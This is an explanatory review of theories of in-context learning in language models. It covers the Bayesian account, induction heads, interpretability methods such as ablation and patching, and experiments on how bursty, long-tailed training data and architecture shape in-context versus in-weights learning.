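# Data distribution, term frequency and task vectors as explanations of in-context learning

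## What is in-context learning, and what would count as explaining it?

In-context learning is the ability of a trained language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it, without any change to its weights. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. In an example from *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023), a model given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" can produce "Yellow". The prompt doesn't name the task, but its two completed pairs are enough for the model to answer with a colour instead of, say, a translation.

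Researchers have offered three main kinds of explanation for in-context learning. The first is based on statistical properties of the training text, such as the way words cluster and repeat. The second is based on how often a task's words and numbers occur in that text. The third is based on vectors (lists of numbers) inside the network that represent the task. Whether these explanations compete depends on which fact about in-context learning each one explains. Working that out takes some background on the models and the experiments people run on them.

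### Pretraining and the parts of a transformer

Developers make a language model by pretraining it on a large body of text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is about 0.69 when the probability is one half and about 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. No step of this procedure is designed to teach the model to learn from examples in a prompt, which is why the ability came as a surprise.

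Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in a way that suits the study of its internal workings. Each token enters as a vector, its embedding, and passes through a stack of layers. A layer consists of several attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network of artificial neurons that works on each position separately. Heads and MLPs take their input from the residual stream and add their output back to it. At each position, the residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added there. After the last layer, the model converts this sum into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into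 probabilities.

For a single attention head, the contribution at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j .$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and the learned matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head reads and writes. The attention weights $A_{ij}$ sum to one and determine how much the head takes from each position. The head computes them by comparing a "query" vector from position $i$ with a "key" vector from position $j$.

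In the fruit prompt, the model makes its prediction from the residual stream at the last arrow. The embedding at that position encodes only an arrow. Only attention heads can bring in the information that the query is corn and that the earlier pairs link foods to their colours, which is why so much research on in-context learning is about heads.

### From GPT-3 to a definition

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, brought in-context learning to wide attention with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights and 96 layers. They gave it tasks with no examples (zero-shot), one example (one-shot) or several (few-shot, typically 10 to 100), and never updated the weights. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Across 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than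 zero-shot scores did.

The examples in a TriviaQA prompt do not contain the answer to the next question, so they must have added the seven points by helping the model use facts it already had. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues kept their terms neutral on whether a model learns a new task at run time or recognises a pattern from training.

Later work drew the distinctions that the footnote left open. In-weights learning means answering from information stored in the weights during training. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested each kind of learning separately, using small transformers trained on labelled images of handwritten characters. To test in-context learning, they show the model two characters that were not in its training data, label them 0 and 1 at random for each sequence, and ask for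 the label of another drawing of one of them. The model can find the answer only in the context. To test in-weights learning, they ask about a character from training that does not appear in the context, so the model has to rely on its weights.

Prompts in ordinary language seldom separate so cleanly. That corn is yellow is a fact in the weights, and that the answer should be a colour comes from the context. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, therefore split the ability itself. Task recognition means using the prompt to identify a task the model already learned in training. Task learning means using the prompt to work out a mapping that training did not supply. Under pure recognition, it should not matter which label goes with which input:

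$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}).$$

A set of film reviews together with the words "positive" and "negative" is enough to suggest sentiment classification, even with the labels scrambled.

Pan and colleagues tested this on 16 classification datasets and three families of models. With random labels in the examples, only recognition can help, and accuracy was above chance but barely changed with model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, beat chance by about 10 points after eight examples. They also replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, redrawn for each prompt, so that the model had to use the pairing of inputs and labels. Accuracy then rose with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models they tested matched their normal accuracy.

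So large models do more than recognise the topic of a prompt. It is hard to say how much more, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, because a model may connect even arbitrary labels to patterns from pretraining, which would make learning such labels an advanced form of recognition. Still, the two abilities can be distinguished in training as well as in testing. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that recognition and learning compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context performance.

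### Two measures under one name

Few-shot accuracy is the share of new queries a model answers correctly when its prompt includes a few worked examples. For example, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) measure it on 19 tasks, using 100 prompts per task, each with ten example pairs and one query.

The other measure needs no tasks at all. Tokens late in a text are easier to predict than early ones, because the model has more to go on, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, took the size of this effect as their score. They compared the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt call the quantity the token-loss difference and write it so that a larger value is better:

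$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}.$$

If the average loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the difference is 0.4.

Olsson and colleagues preferred this measure because it does not depend on anyone's choice of tasks, but they conceded that it fails to isolate particular behaviours. This is a serious weakness. Late in a novel, for example, the characters' names are easy to predict because they have occurred before, so a model could improve a lot on this measure by repeating names and still fail on the fruit prompt. Yin and Steinhardt found that disabling some attention heads in real models lowers few-shot accuracy with little effect on the token-loss difference, while disabling others affects the token-loss difference but has little effect on accuracy. Two papers on "in-context learning" may therefore disagree only because they measured different things.

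### How an induction head works

The best understood mechanism for using context is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues discovered in transformers with two layers and no MLPs. It completes a repeated pattern. Given a sequence in which token A was followed by token B, and in which A has now occurred again, it raises the probability of B. The work takes two steps, in two different layers:

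1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of B now carries a mark that A came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head acts at the second A. Its query matches positions that carry the mark "A came just before", so it attends to B, copies it, and raises B's logit.

Each key describes the previous token, so a match lands on the token *after* the earlier A. Because the second step needs the result of the first, a model with a single attention layer cannot form an induction head this way. Olsson and colleagues define these heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and increase that token's logit (copying). Random tokens make the test strict because knowing which words usually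 go together doesn't help. On ordinary text, the same head would continue "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" with "sat".

Literal copying does not solve the fruit prompt. The last token is an arrow, and "Red" and "Green" followed the earlier arrows, so a strict induction head promotes those two colours, both wrong for corn. Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models contain looser induction heads, which match similar rather than identical tokens. They had causal evidence for small models but mostly correlational evidence for large ones.

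### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers get causal evidence about a network's parts by interfering with them. Ablation means disabling a component to see what depends on it. (Researchers use the same word for removing part of the training data and training again.) The simplest method, zero ablation, replaces the component's output with zeros. But zero has no special meaning to the network, so later layers may fail merely because their input is unlike any they normally get. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, this deletes the information that varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. What the experiment tests therefore depends on the choice of prompts. If every prompt asks for a colour, the average may still encode "colour", whereas averaging over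 many different tasks will mostly remove that information.

Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), an experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one activation with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation helps carry information about which landmark the sentence names. Both prompts are English statements about a location, so patching does not identify the parts of the network that handle English or locations in general.

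Researchers usually call the prompt that produces the behaviour of interest "clean" and the altered one "corrupted". *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) scores a patch from the clean run into the corrupted run by the fraction of performance it restores:

$$R = \frac{s_p - s_0}{s_1 - s_0},$$

where $s_1$ is the model's performance in the clean run, $s_0$ its performance in the corrupted run, and $s_p$ its performance in the corrupted run with the patch in place. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing and a value of 1 that it restored the behaviour in full.

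A high score shows that the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. To test whether it is necessary, one patches the corrupted activation into the clean run and checks whether the behaviour breaks. Neither result implies the other. If two heads can each do a job alone, restoring either one repairs the behaviour but breaking only one has no effect, so an experimenter who only breaks heads one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Heimersheim and Nanda describe something similar in real networks, where "backup heads" become active when another head is disrupted. They cite a measurement by McGrath and colleagues (2023) in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. A small drop after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component was not contributing.

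### The Bayesian account

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, approached the matter from the side of probability. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), they were the first to do so. Bayesian inference starts with probabilities for several hypotheses and reweights them by how well each one predicted the evidence. The hypotheses here are hidden tasks. With $D$ for the examples in the prompt, $x$ for the query, $y$ for the answer and $z$ for the task, the claim is that a model predicts according to

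$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid D)\, dz .$$

Here $p(z \mid D)$ is the probability that $z$ is the task, given the examples, and $p(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability that $y$ is the right answer to the query if $z$ is the task. The integral averages the second probability over all possible tasks, weighting each task by the first. Xie and colleagues keep the whole prompt in both factors. The shorter form, which *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) also uses, assumes that the examples affect the answer only by giving information about the task, and that the query gives no information about the task.

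As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there are two possible tasks, "give the colour" and "give any associated word", equally probable at the start. For corn, the answer "Yellow" has probability 0.8 under the colour task and 0.1 under the other, so with no examples its predicted probability is 0.45. Suppose also that each example pair is five times as probable under the colour task. After "Apple → Red", the odds favour the colour task 5 to 1 and the prediction rises to 0.68. After "Lime → Green", the odds are 25 to 1 and it rises to 0.77. The network's weights have not changed. More examples can bring the prediction close to 0.8 but no higher, because that is the probability of "Yellow" under the colour task, which depends on what the model knows about corn.

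Xie and colleagues propose that next-token training produces in-context learning because documents are coherent. A short biography, for example, tends to move from name to nationality to occupation, and a model that infers what kind of document it is reading will predict the next token better. The same inference, applied to "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", yields "Polish".

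Prompts differ from ordinary documents, though. A biography does not normally jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such jumps count as misleading evidence about the task. Xie and colleagues prove that inference can still succeed in a simplified setting where documents are generated by hidden Markov models (random processes that move between unseen states and emit a token at each). After $n$ examples, the weight of a wrong task relative to the right one is $\exp(n\, r_n)$, where $r_n$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If each example carries more evidence about the task than the jumps take away, $r_n$ settles at a negative value and the wrong task's relative weight shrinks exponentially. The proof assumes that the model fits the training distribution perfectly and that the prompt's task is among those in training.

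They also trained small models on synthetic text of this kind, with five hidden concepts and about 10 million tokens. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training text came from a single concept or when the prompts came from concepts absent from training. The second failure fits the theory, in which a model can only select among the tasks it has, but it fits GPT-3 less well. A Stanford AI Lab blog post describes a test by Rong in which GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to map sports to animals and vegetables to sports. The post suggests that a hidden task may be a combination of several parts, so a model could still handle new combinations of familiar parts. That is plausible, but it makes the account harder to refute, since almost any task can be described as a new combination of parts.

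The argument itself has also drawn objections. *In-Context Learning, In Context*, a review of the competing theories in The Gradient, reports Gabriel Poesia's objection that although an ideal Bayesian predictor would learn in context and make as few errors as possible, a model that makes equally few errors does not necessarily work the same way. Ferenc Huszár objected that the proof makes very strong assumptions about how the prompt relates to the training distribution. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian idea to large models in practical settings, but the idea has not displaced its competitors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still lists several interpretations, including the view that attention carries out a form of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, while the model reads the prompt.

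### Three questions, and what a real conflict would look like

"Why does in-context learning happen?" can mean at least three things: what in training makes the ability form, on which inputs a trained model does it well, and how the network computes the answer at run time. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) draws part of this distinction by separating how the ability emerges in pretraining from why it works during inference. Hendel and colleagues also treat its emergence and its mechanism as separate matters.

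The data-distribution explanation concerns how in-context learning develops during training. Chan and colleagues found that their small transformers learned in context only when the training data were bursty, with items recurring in clusters, and contained many rare classes. Testing such a claim requires changing the data and training again. Term frequency helps explain which inputs a trained model handles well. Razeghi and colleagues (2022) showed that the language model GPT-J did better on arithmetic problems whose numbers were common in its training text, which researchers can check without retraining. Task vectors concern what happens inside the model as it processes a prompt. Hendel and colleagues, and independently Todd and colleagues (2024), extracted an activation from a prompt with examples and inserted it into a run without examples, and the model did the task.

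All of these findings can be true together. Clustered data could lead a network to form a mechanism, the mechanism could represent the task as a vector, and the vector could then work better on common words than on rare ones. The Bayesian account does not give a reason to choose between them either, because it describes which probabilities the model should output but not how the network arrives at them. The Stanford AI Lab post counts the term-frequency result as support for the Bayesian account, on the grounds that a model has better evidence for locating the task when the terms appeared often in its training data.

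Two explanations conflict when they predict different results for the same model, on the same inputs, by the same measure. To test clustering against term frequency, one could train two models on corpora with identical word counts, keeping the natural clusters in the first corpus and spreading each word's occurrences evenly through the second. Both models should reach the same few-shot accuracy if only frequency matters for in-context learning, but the second should fail if clustering is necessary. The second corpus would have to preserve grammar and meaning as far as possible, because damage to either could also cause the failure.

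A strong version of the frequency explanation, in which the model only recalls what it has often seen together, also conflicts with task learning. If it were correct, models would fail when arbitrary labels are redrawn for every prompt. The results of Pan and colleagues are evidence against this, at least for large models, but they don't conflict with the milder claim that familiar terms make a task easier.

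A patching experiment could link term frequency to task vectors by testing whether rare words make it harder for a model to identify the task or to recall the answer. The experiment would insert a task vector from a prompt full of common words into a run whose examples and query use rare ones. If accuracy recovers, the rare words in the examples had kept the model from identifying the task. If accuracy stays low, the model had identified the task but could not recall the fact, for example because the task was to name a fruit's colour and that fruit seldom appeared in the training data. Contradicting the task-vector explanation would take a stronger result. The explanation would be wrong for a model that kept its good few-shot accuracy after ablation of every head that carries the task vector, with backup heads ruled out, whatever data the model was trained on.

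## Does clustered, long-tailed training data produce in-context learning?

Chan and colleagues proposed that three properties of natural language data give rise to in-context learning in models that weren't trained for it. The first is burstiness, which means that words occur in clusters. The word "photosynthesis" is rare in English, but a text that contains it once will probably contain it again a few lines later. Second, word frequencies follow a Zipfian distribution, with a few very common words and a long tail of rare ones. Third, the meaning of a word can change with its context, as with "bank".

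They compared text with the data used in two older training methods. In standard supervised learning, every class of item recurs evenly and keeps its label, so a network can store the labels in its weights without needing context. In meta-training, researchers use new items or new labels in every sequence, so the network has to rely on context. Text falls between the two. Common words recur often enough for a model to learn them gradually. A rare word tends to appear several times in one passage and then not again for a long time, which makes that passage a little like a meta-training sequence.

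### An experiment with handwritten characters

Changing one of these properties in real text tends to change others, so Chan and colleagues built artificial sequences from Omniglot, which contains 1,623 characters from various alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each character is a class. A training sequence consists of eight drawings, each followed by its label (an integer), and then a ninth drawing, the query, whose label the model has to predict. The model is a transformer with 12 layers and about 830,000 weights. A small image network, trained jointly with the transformer, turns the drawings into vectors.

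Each character keeps the same label throughout training. In a bursty sequence, the query's class appears three times among the eight context pairs. A second class also appears three times, so that the model can't succeed by repeating the most common label. The remaining sequences draw their classes at random from 1,600, so the query's class appears in only about one in 200 of them.

The model can therefore solve a bursty sequence either by finding a matching drawing in the context and copying its label, or by recalling the label from its weights. Both methods give the right answer, so the training loss doesn't show which one the model uses, and Chan and colleagues needed a separate test for each.

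The in-context test uses new characters with random labels, and the context contains four drawings of each of two characters. The test compares only the model's scores for 0 and 1, the two labels in use, so chance is 1/2. If it counted all possible labels, a model could beat chance by naming either label in the context. The in-weights test uses characters from training that don't appear in the context. Any training label could be the answer, so chance is about 1/1600. An accuracy of 50% is therefore no better than guessing on the in-context test, but on the in-weights test it shows a lot of memorisation.

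### Burstiness, and making classes harder to memorise

A larger share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, trained a transformer of the same depth on the same task for 100,000 steps, a fifth as long as the original runs, and got these accuracies:

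| Bursty sequences | Zipf exponent | In-context accuracy | In-weights accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 50.5% | 51.5% |
| 50% | 0 | 64.5% | 17.8% |
| 90% | 0 | 73.1% | 4.1% |
| 90% | 1 | 84.2% | 65.1% |
| 90% | 2 | 49.7% | 98.0% |

An exponent of 0 means all classes are equally common, and higher exponents mean a more skewed distribution. In the first three rows, where only burstiness changes, the model goes from memorising half the labels and ignoring the context to using the context and not memorising the labels.

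Chan and colleagues then found that burstiness was not enough without a large number of classes. They kept 90% of the sequences bursty and varied the number of classes. Going from 100 to 1,600 classes, which made each class rarer, improved in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning. Both trends continued when they rotated and mirrored the drawings to get 12,800 classes. Some characters look the same after a rotation or reflection, so a few drawings in this set appear under two different labels, which may have added to the effect.

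In another experiment, each class had several possible labels. The label varied between sequences but stayed the same within each one, much as the word "bank" usually keeps one meaning throughout a page. More labels per class led to more in-context learning.

Chan and colleagues also varied how much the members of a class differ. At one extreme, each class was a single unchanging image, so a bursty context contained exact copies of the query. At the other, each class included all 20 people's drawings. Intermediate levels added random noise to the single image. In-context learning tended to increase with variation and in-weights learning to decrease. This surprised the researchers, since variation makes the problem harder whichever way the model solves it. Variation hindered memorisation more than use of the context, but only up to a point, because the model has to recognise two different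 drawings as the same character before it can copy a label from one to the other.

All three changes make it harder to store labels in the weights. With 1,600 classes instead of 100, each class appears as the query one-sixteenth as often. With two equally likely labels per class, a model relying only on memory can be right only half the time, and its loss cannot fall below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. With 20 drawings per class, the model has to learn a category rather than a single picture. But matching and copying work the same way for every character, so the model practices them on every bursty sequence.

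The smaller number of exposures is only part of the explanation. Even when Chan and colleagues compared models at equal exposures per class, the model trained on 1,600 classes memorised much more slowly. This is probably because a model that already gets most bursty sequences right by copying has little loss left to reduce by storing the labels.

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, worked out a theory of this competition. (The first author is Bryan Chan, not the Stephanie Chan who led the Omniglot study.) Their model contains two predictors and, for each input, uses the one with the lower expected error. One predictor looks only at the query and relies on memory. If the query $x$ has appeared $N_x$ times in training and there are $C$ possible labels, its loss exceeds the best possible loss by roughly

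$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln N_x}{N_x}.$$

With ten labels, this comes to about 1.0 after ten appearances, 0.2 after a hundred and 0.03 after a thousand. The other predictor averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to items that resemble the query. Its loss depends on how many of those labels are irrelevant, not on how often $x$ appeared in training. If three of eight pairs in the context have the right label, the theory's bounds put this loss between about 0.2 and 1.0 under its illustrative settings. Predicting from memory would then start to have the lower loss somewhere between ten and a hundred appearances. Rare classes take longest to reach that point, so a long tail of them keeps the context useful.

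The theory also implies that a model can stop using the context once it has seen even the rare classes often enough. Consistent with this, Chan and colleagues saw some of their models shift towards in-weights learning late in training. But the theory assumes that the matching mechanism already exists, so it explains when a model would use the context but not how the network develops that ability.

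### A skewed distribution lets both abilities coexist

In all of these experiments the classes were equally common, and no model was good at both kinds of learning. Large language models are, so Chan and colleagues looked for a property of text that could account for it. They tried Zipfian distributions, in which the probability of the class with rank $r$ is

$$p(r) \propto \frac{1}{r^{\alpha}},$$

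where rank 1 is the most common class and the exponent $\alpha$ sets the skew. They used 12,800 classes and 90% bursty sequences.

The exponent $\alpha$ controls how unevenly the draws are spread across these classes. When $\alpha = 0$, each class makes up one in 12,800 draws. When $\alpha = 1$, the ten most common classes make up about 29% of the draws, and a class in the middle of the ranking makes up about one in 64,000. When $\alpha = 2$, the top ten make up 94%, leaving about 6% for the other 12,790 classes.

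The models learned in context and memorised nothing when the data had no skew, but with a lot of skew they memorised the common classes and lost in-context learning. At an exponent of 1 they did well on both tests, with the in-weights test restricted to the ten most common classes. Chan and colleagues suggest that the common classes recur often enough for the weights to store them, while using the context still helps with the rare ones. Chen and colleagues also found good scores on both tests only at an exponent of 1.

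Accuracy on all the other classes stayed at chance for every exponent. Chan and colleagues conclude that their models never memorised rare items, but this accuracy is an average over 12,790 classes, almost all of them very rare. It doesn't show whether a model had learned, say, the twentieth most common character.

The exponent of natural languages is also about 1, but Chan and colleagues call the match a coincidence and warn that the best exponent for both abilities may depend on the training regime. In their appendix, they also scored the in-context test over all possible labels instead of just 0 and 1. The models trained with an exponent of 1 then did relatively poorly, because they often answered with a label that was not in the context. These models could use the context when the scoring restricted them to its two labels, but they did not reliably do so without that restriction.

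### The dispute over architecture

Chan and colleagues also replaced the transformer with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry forward a summary of fixed size. They tried a simple recurrent network and an LSTM (long short-term memory), which is designed to retain information for longer. They did 90 training runs across the transformers and recurrent networks, with varied learning rates, on data with 1,600 classes and 90% bursty sequences. No recurrent network got above chance on the in-context test. The transformers matched or slightly outperformed them on the in-weights test, so the recurrent networks had not simply memorised instead. Chan and colleagues concluded that in-context learning needs both the right data and the right architecture.

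Xie and colleagues had already found that LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, learned in context on their synthetic text, as did transformers. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, then tested 13 architectures, including three kinds of recurrent network, two convolutional networks (which combine neighbouring elements through a sliding window) and several newer alternatives to attention. All 13 learned to use the context when a task could not be solved without it.

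They also repeated the Omniglot experiment, in 1,512 training runs. No architecture learned in context without bursty sequences. When half the sequences were bursty, a transformer built like Llama 2 readily learned in context but one built like GPT-2 did not, although the two differ mainly in position encoding and activation function. When 90% were bursty, the GPT-2 design and several alternatives to attention consistently learned in context. The recurrent networks failed on average, as in the original study, but their best runs succeeded. Only one of the 13 architectures, a simple convolutional one, never learned in context on this task.

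Lee and colleagues attribute the recurrent networks' success to a lucky choice of training settings, but even a few lucky runs are enough to refute the claim that such networks can't do the task. The original finding now holds only as a difference in how readily architectures learn in context. RetNet, one of the alternatives to attention, shows how large that difference can be. It was among the best performers when it could solve the task only by using the context, but when it could also memorise, it learned in context in just 2 of 108 runs.

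Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, trained plain MLPs, which have neither attention nor recurrence, on a similar problem. The items were points from a number of clusters, each with a fixed label. With 2,048 clusters and eight context pairs, four from each cluster represented, the MLPs reached a loss near zero using about as much compute as a transformer. As the number of clusters grew, every architecture they tested switched from in-weights to in-context learning, so the effect of having many classes doesn't depend on attention. The MLPs needed somewhat more clusters than the transformers did.

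On a second task, inferring a linear function from examples, the MLPs failed once the context held more than 26 examples, while the transformers handled longer contexts. Tong and Pehlevan leave open how MLPs would compare with transformers at scale on real tasks.

Fairly small changes in a transformer's design can also determine whether it learns in context. With 4 layers instead of 12, the models of Chen and colleagues stayed at chance on the in-context test under every data distribution they tried. Keeping 12 layers but enlarging the image network had almost the same effect. Their explanation is that if the vector for a drawing already contains everything the model needs to name the character, the model gains little from using the context. Even widening the transformer's internal vectors from 64 to 72 numbers lowered in-context accuracy from 84% to 51% on the distribution that had worked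 best.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained transformers on Omniglot sequences that were all bursty. One design applied the same four layers three times. The other began with four layers and grew to twelve by duplicating them during training. Both designs stayed better at in-context learning, and memorised less, than an ordinary 12-layer transformer trained on the same data. But the grown model did no better than an ordinary four-layer transformer, so in this experiment the ordinary four-layer transformer did better than the 12-layer one, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found. The two studies differ in several training details, and neither establishes the effect of depth in general.

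When Kapl and colleagues reassigned the labels in every sequence, so that memorising them was useless, all of their models eventually got close to 100% accuracy, and architecture affected only how quickly they did so. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' result: most architectures can learn in context when they have to, and they differ mainly in what they do when memorising would also work.

The trade-off between the two kinds of learning also depends on the network's design. Chen and colleagues built a network that processes the context and the query in separate pathways and answers by comparing their outputs. It scored about 90% on both tests with equally common classes, and about as well when only 10% of the sequences were bursty. A Zipfian distribution is therefore not the only way to get both abilities in a single model. However, much of the solution is built into their network. For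 every class in the context, it replaces the stored representation with one computed from the context, and it learned to do this properly only when they added noise during training.

### From characters to language and video

These results come from small networks that classify pictures by predicting one label at the end of a sequence, whereas a language model predicts every token. A language model's contexts are also much longer than eight pairs, and text doesn't come as neat pairs of items and labels. Chan and colleagues list symbolic inputs and next-token prediction as things still to test.

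The term "burstiness" means something narrower here than in linguistics. In a bursty Omniglot sequence, the query has always appeared before, and the label that followed it is always correct. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) treats burstiness in this sense as an increase in both the frequency and the reliability of repetition. In real text, a word can recur in clusters but be followed by something different each time.

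Chen and colleagues made the data more like language by replacing the drawings with token embeddings from Llama models, sorted into clusters that served as classes. They kept 90% of the sequences bursty and used a Zipf exponent of 1, the combination that had worked best with drawings. With embeddings from each of three Llama models, the transformers memorised at least 96% of the labels but stayed at chance on the in-context test. This is strong evidence that these statistics are not sufficient on their own. They may still matter in language models, because the embeddings used here came from fully trained models and were already rich in information, much like the output of the larger image network, whereas a language model starts training without such embeddings.

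Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting In-Context Learning in Vision-Language Models for Videos*, tried to carry the three properties over to much larger models. They started from BLIP-2, which connects an image encoder to a pretrained language model, and trained only the connecting part, which has 188 million weights. The task was to describe what a person wearing a camera is doing, given up to 16 other clips with descriptions. In a bursty context, half the clips shared the verb of the query's action and half shared its noun, but none shared both. If the query showed someone cutting a carrot, the context could include cutting bread and washing a carrot, so the model had to combine parts of several descriptions instead of copying one.

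Models trained in this way improved with every increase in the number of example clips, including on rare actions that were absent from their training data. Two existing video models, Kosmos-2 and Otter, did not improve with more examples, even though their developers had trained them on vastly more data that mixed text and images. Yu and colleagues then removed the properties one at a time:

- With random clips in place of bursty contexts, the models improved up to four examples and then levelled off or got worse.
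- With only the 100 most common actions in the training data, in-context learning was clearly weaker. With the top 500 it was only slightly weaker, and those models did better without any examples, a sign of the same trade-off that Chan and colleagues had found.
- With a single standard word for each verb and object, so that synonyms and double meanings disappeared, the models still learned in context but mostly did a little worse.

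The pattern matches the Omniglot results, but each comparison has an alternative explanation. All the models were tested on bursty contexts, so those trained on random contexts faced an unfamiliar kind of prompt as well as lacking bursty training. Cutting the data to the top 100 actions reduced the number of distinct actions along with the skew, and the number of classes had its own effect in the Omniglot experiments. Most importantly, BLIP-2's language model was already pretrained on text, and its weights stayed frozen. Yu and colleagues showed that bursty, varied data can teach a system to apply in-context learning to video, but not how the ability first forms in a language model. Testing that would require changing the text from the start of pretraining.

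## Which property of the data matters: clustering, exact repetition or a long tail?

A bursty Omniglot sequence differs from a random one in several ways at once: the query's class recurs, it appears three times, its label is always right, and the recurring drawings resemble the query but are not identical to it. Later experiments varied these features separately, first with images and then with text, and suggest that reliable repetition matters most. A network learns to use its context when items recur in a form it can easily match and tend to be followed by the same thing each time. A long tail of rare items also helps, mainly by making memorising less useful.

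### Exact copies

In *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on Omniglot and on three harder image datasets: CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101, which each contain photographs from about a hundred categories, and DTD, which contains textures. They made 90% of the training sequences bursty, as Chan and colleagues had. Their main test used contexts with two images from each of four new classes, so random guessing would be 25% accurate. Burstiness alone produced in-context learning on Omniglot but not on any of the other three datasets.

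Bratulić and colleagues then replaced the three related images in each bursty context with three copies of the query image. Models trained this way learned in context on all three datasets, with little change in their in-weights learning. On Omniglot, a single copy among the eight context pairs was enough. They conclude that burstiness is not essential. This is true if burstiness means several repeats, but the query's class still has to appear once in the context, because otherwise the model would have no correct label to copy.

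Their explanation starts from the two halves of an induction head. Here the previous-token head copies information about each image into the label that follows it, and the later head matches the query to one of those labels. Neither half lowers the loss without the other, because the later head has nothing to match unless the labels carry information about their images, and that information is useless unless the later head can recognise a related image.

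Matching photographs is hard in itself, because two pictures of a leopard can have very little in common pixel by pixel. An exact copy makes matching trivial, because the model only has to check whether two vectors are the same. The previous-token head then becomes useful as soon as it starts to form, so the mutual dependence no longer delays learning.

Attention patterns in a small three-layer model fit this account. When the training data included copies, each label attended to the image before it in the first layer, and the query attended to the correct label in the second. Without copies, images attended to other images and no previous-token head appeared. This evidence is correlational because it comes from observing the heads, not ablating them.

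Bratulić and colleagues also tried brain recordings (EEG) of people imagining movements, such as moving the left hand. They trained on four datasets and tested on a fifth, with three examples of each of three movements in the context. The examples and the query came from different people, and guessing gives about 33%:

| Training sequences | BNCI | HGD | Zhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty | 33.5% | 33.2% | 33.8% |
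| Bursty, some labels swapped | 35.2% | 34.8% | 38.8% |
| Bursty, some labels swapped, exact copies | 37.6% | 39.7% | 47.7% |

Burstiness alone again didn't help. Label swapping gives the query's class another class's label in 10 to 15% of sequences. If the class also occurs in the context, its label changes there too, so the model can get the right answer from the context but not from memory. Adding copies raised accuracy by a further 2 to 9 points. The improvement is modest on two of the three datasets, and the comparison doesn't show what copies would do without swapped labels.

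Swapping labels had a larger effect on Omniglot. With only 200 classes, a model trained on ordinary bursty sequences memorised the labels and did not use the context, but it learned in context when labels were swapped in 20% of the sequences. A transformer given a pretrained image network memorised quickly and never learned in context. Chen and colleagues had found a similar result when they enlarged their image network. So copies make the context easier to use, while other changes to the data or the model make memorising harder or easier. Both affect whether the model memorises or learns in context.

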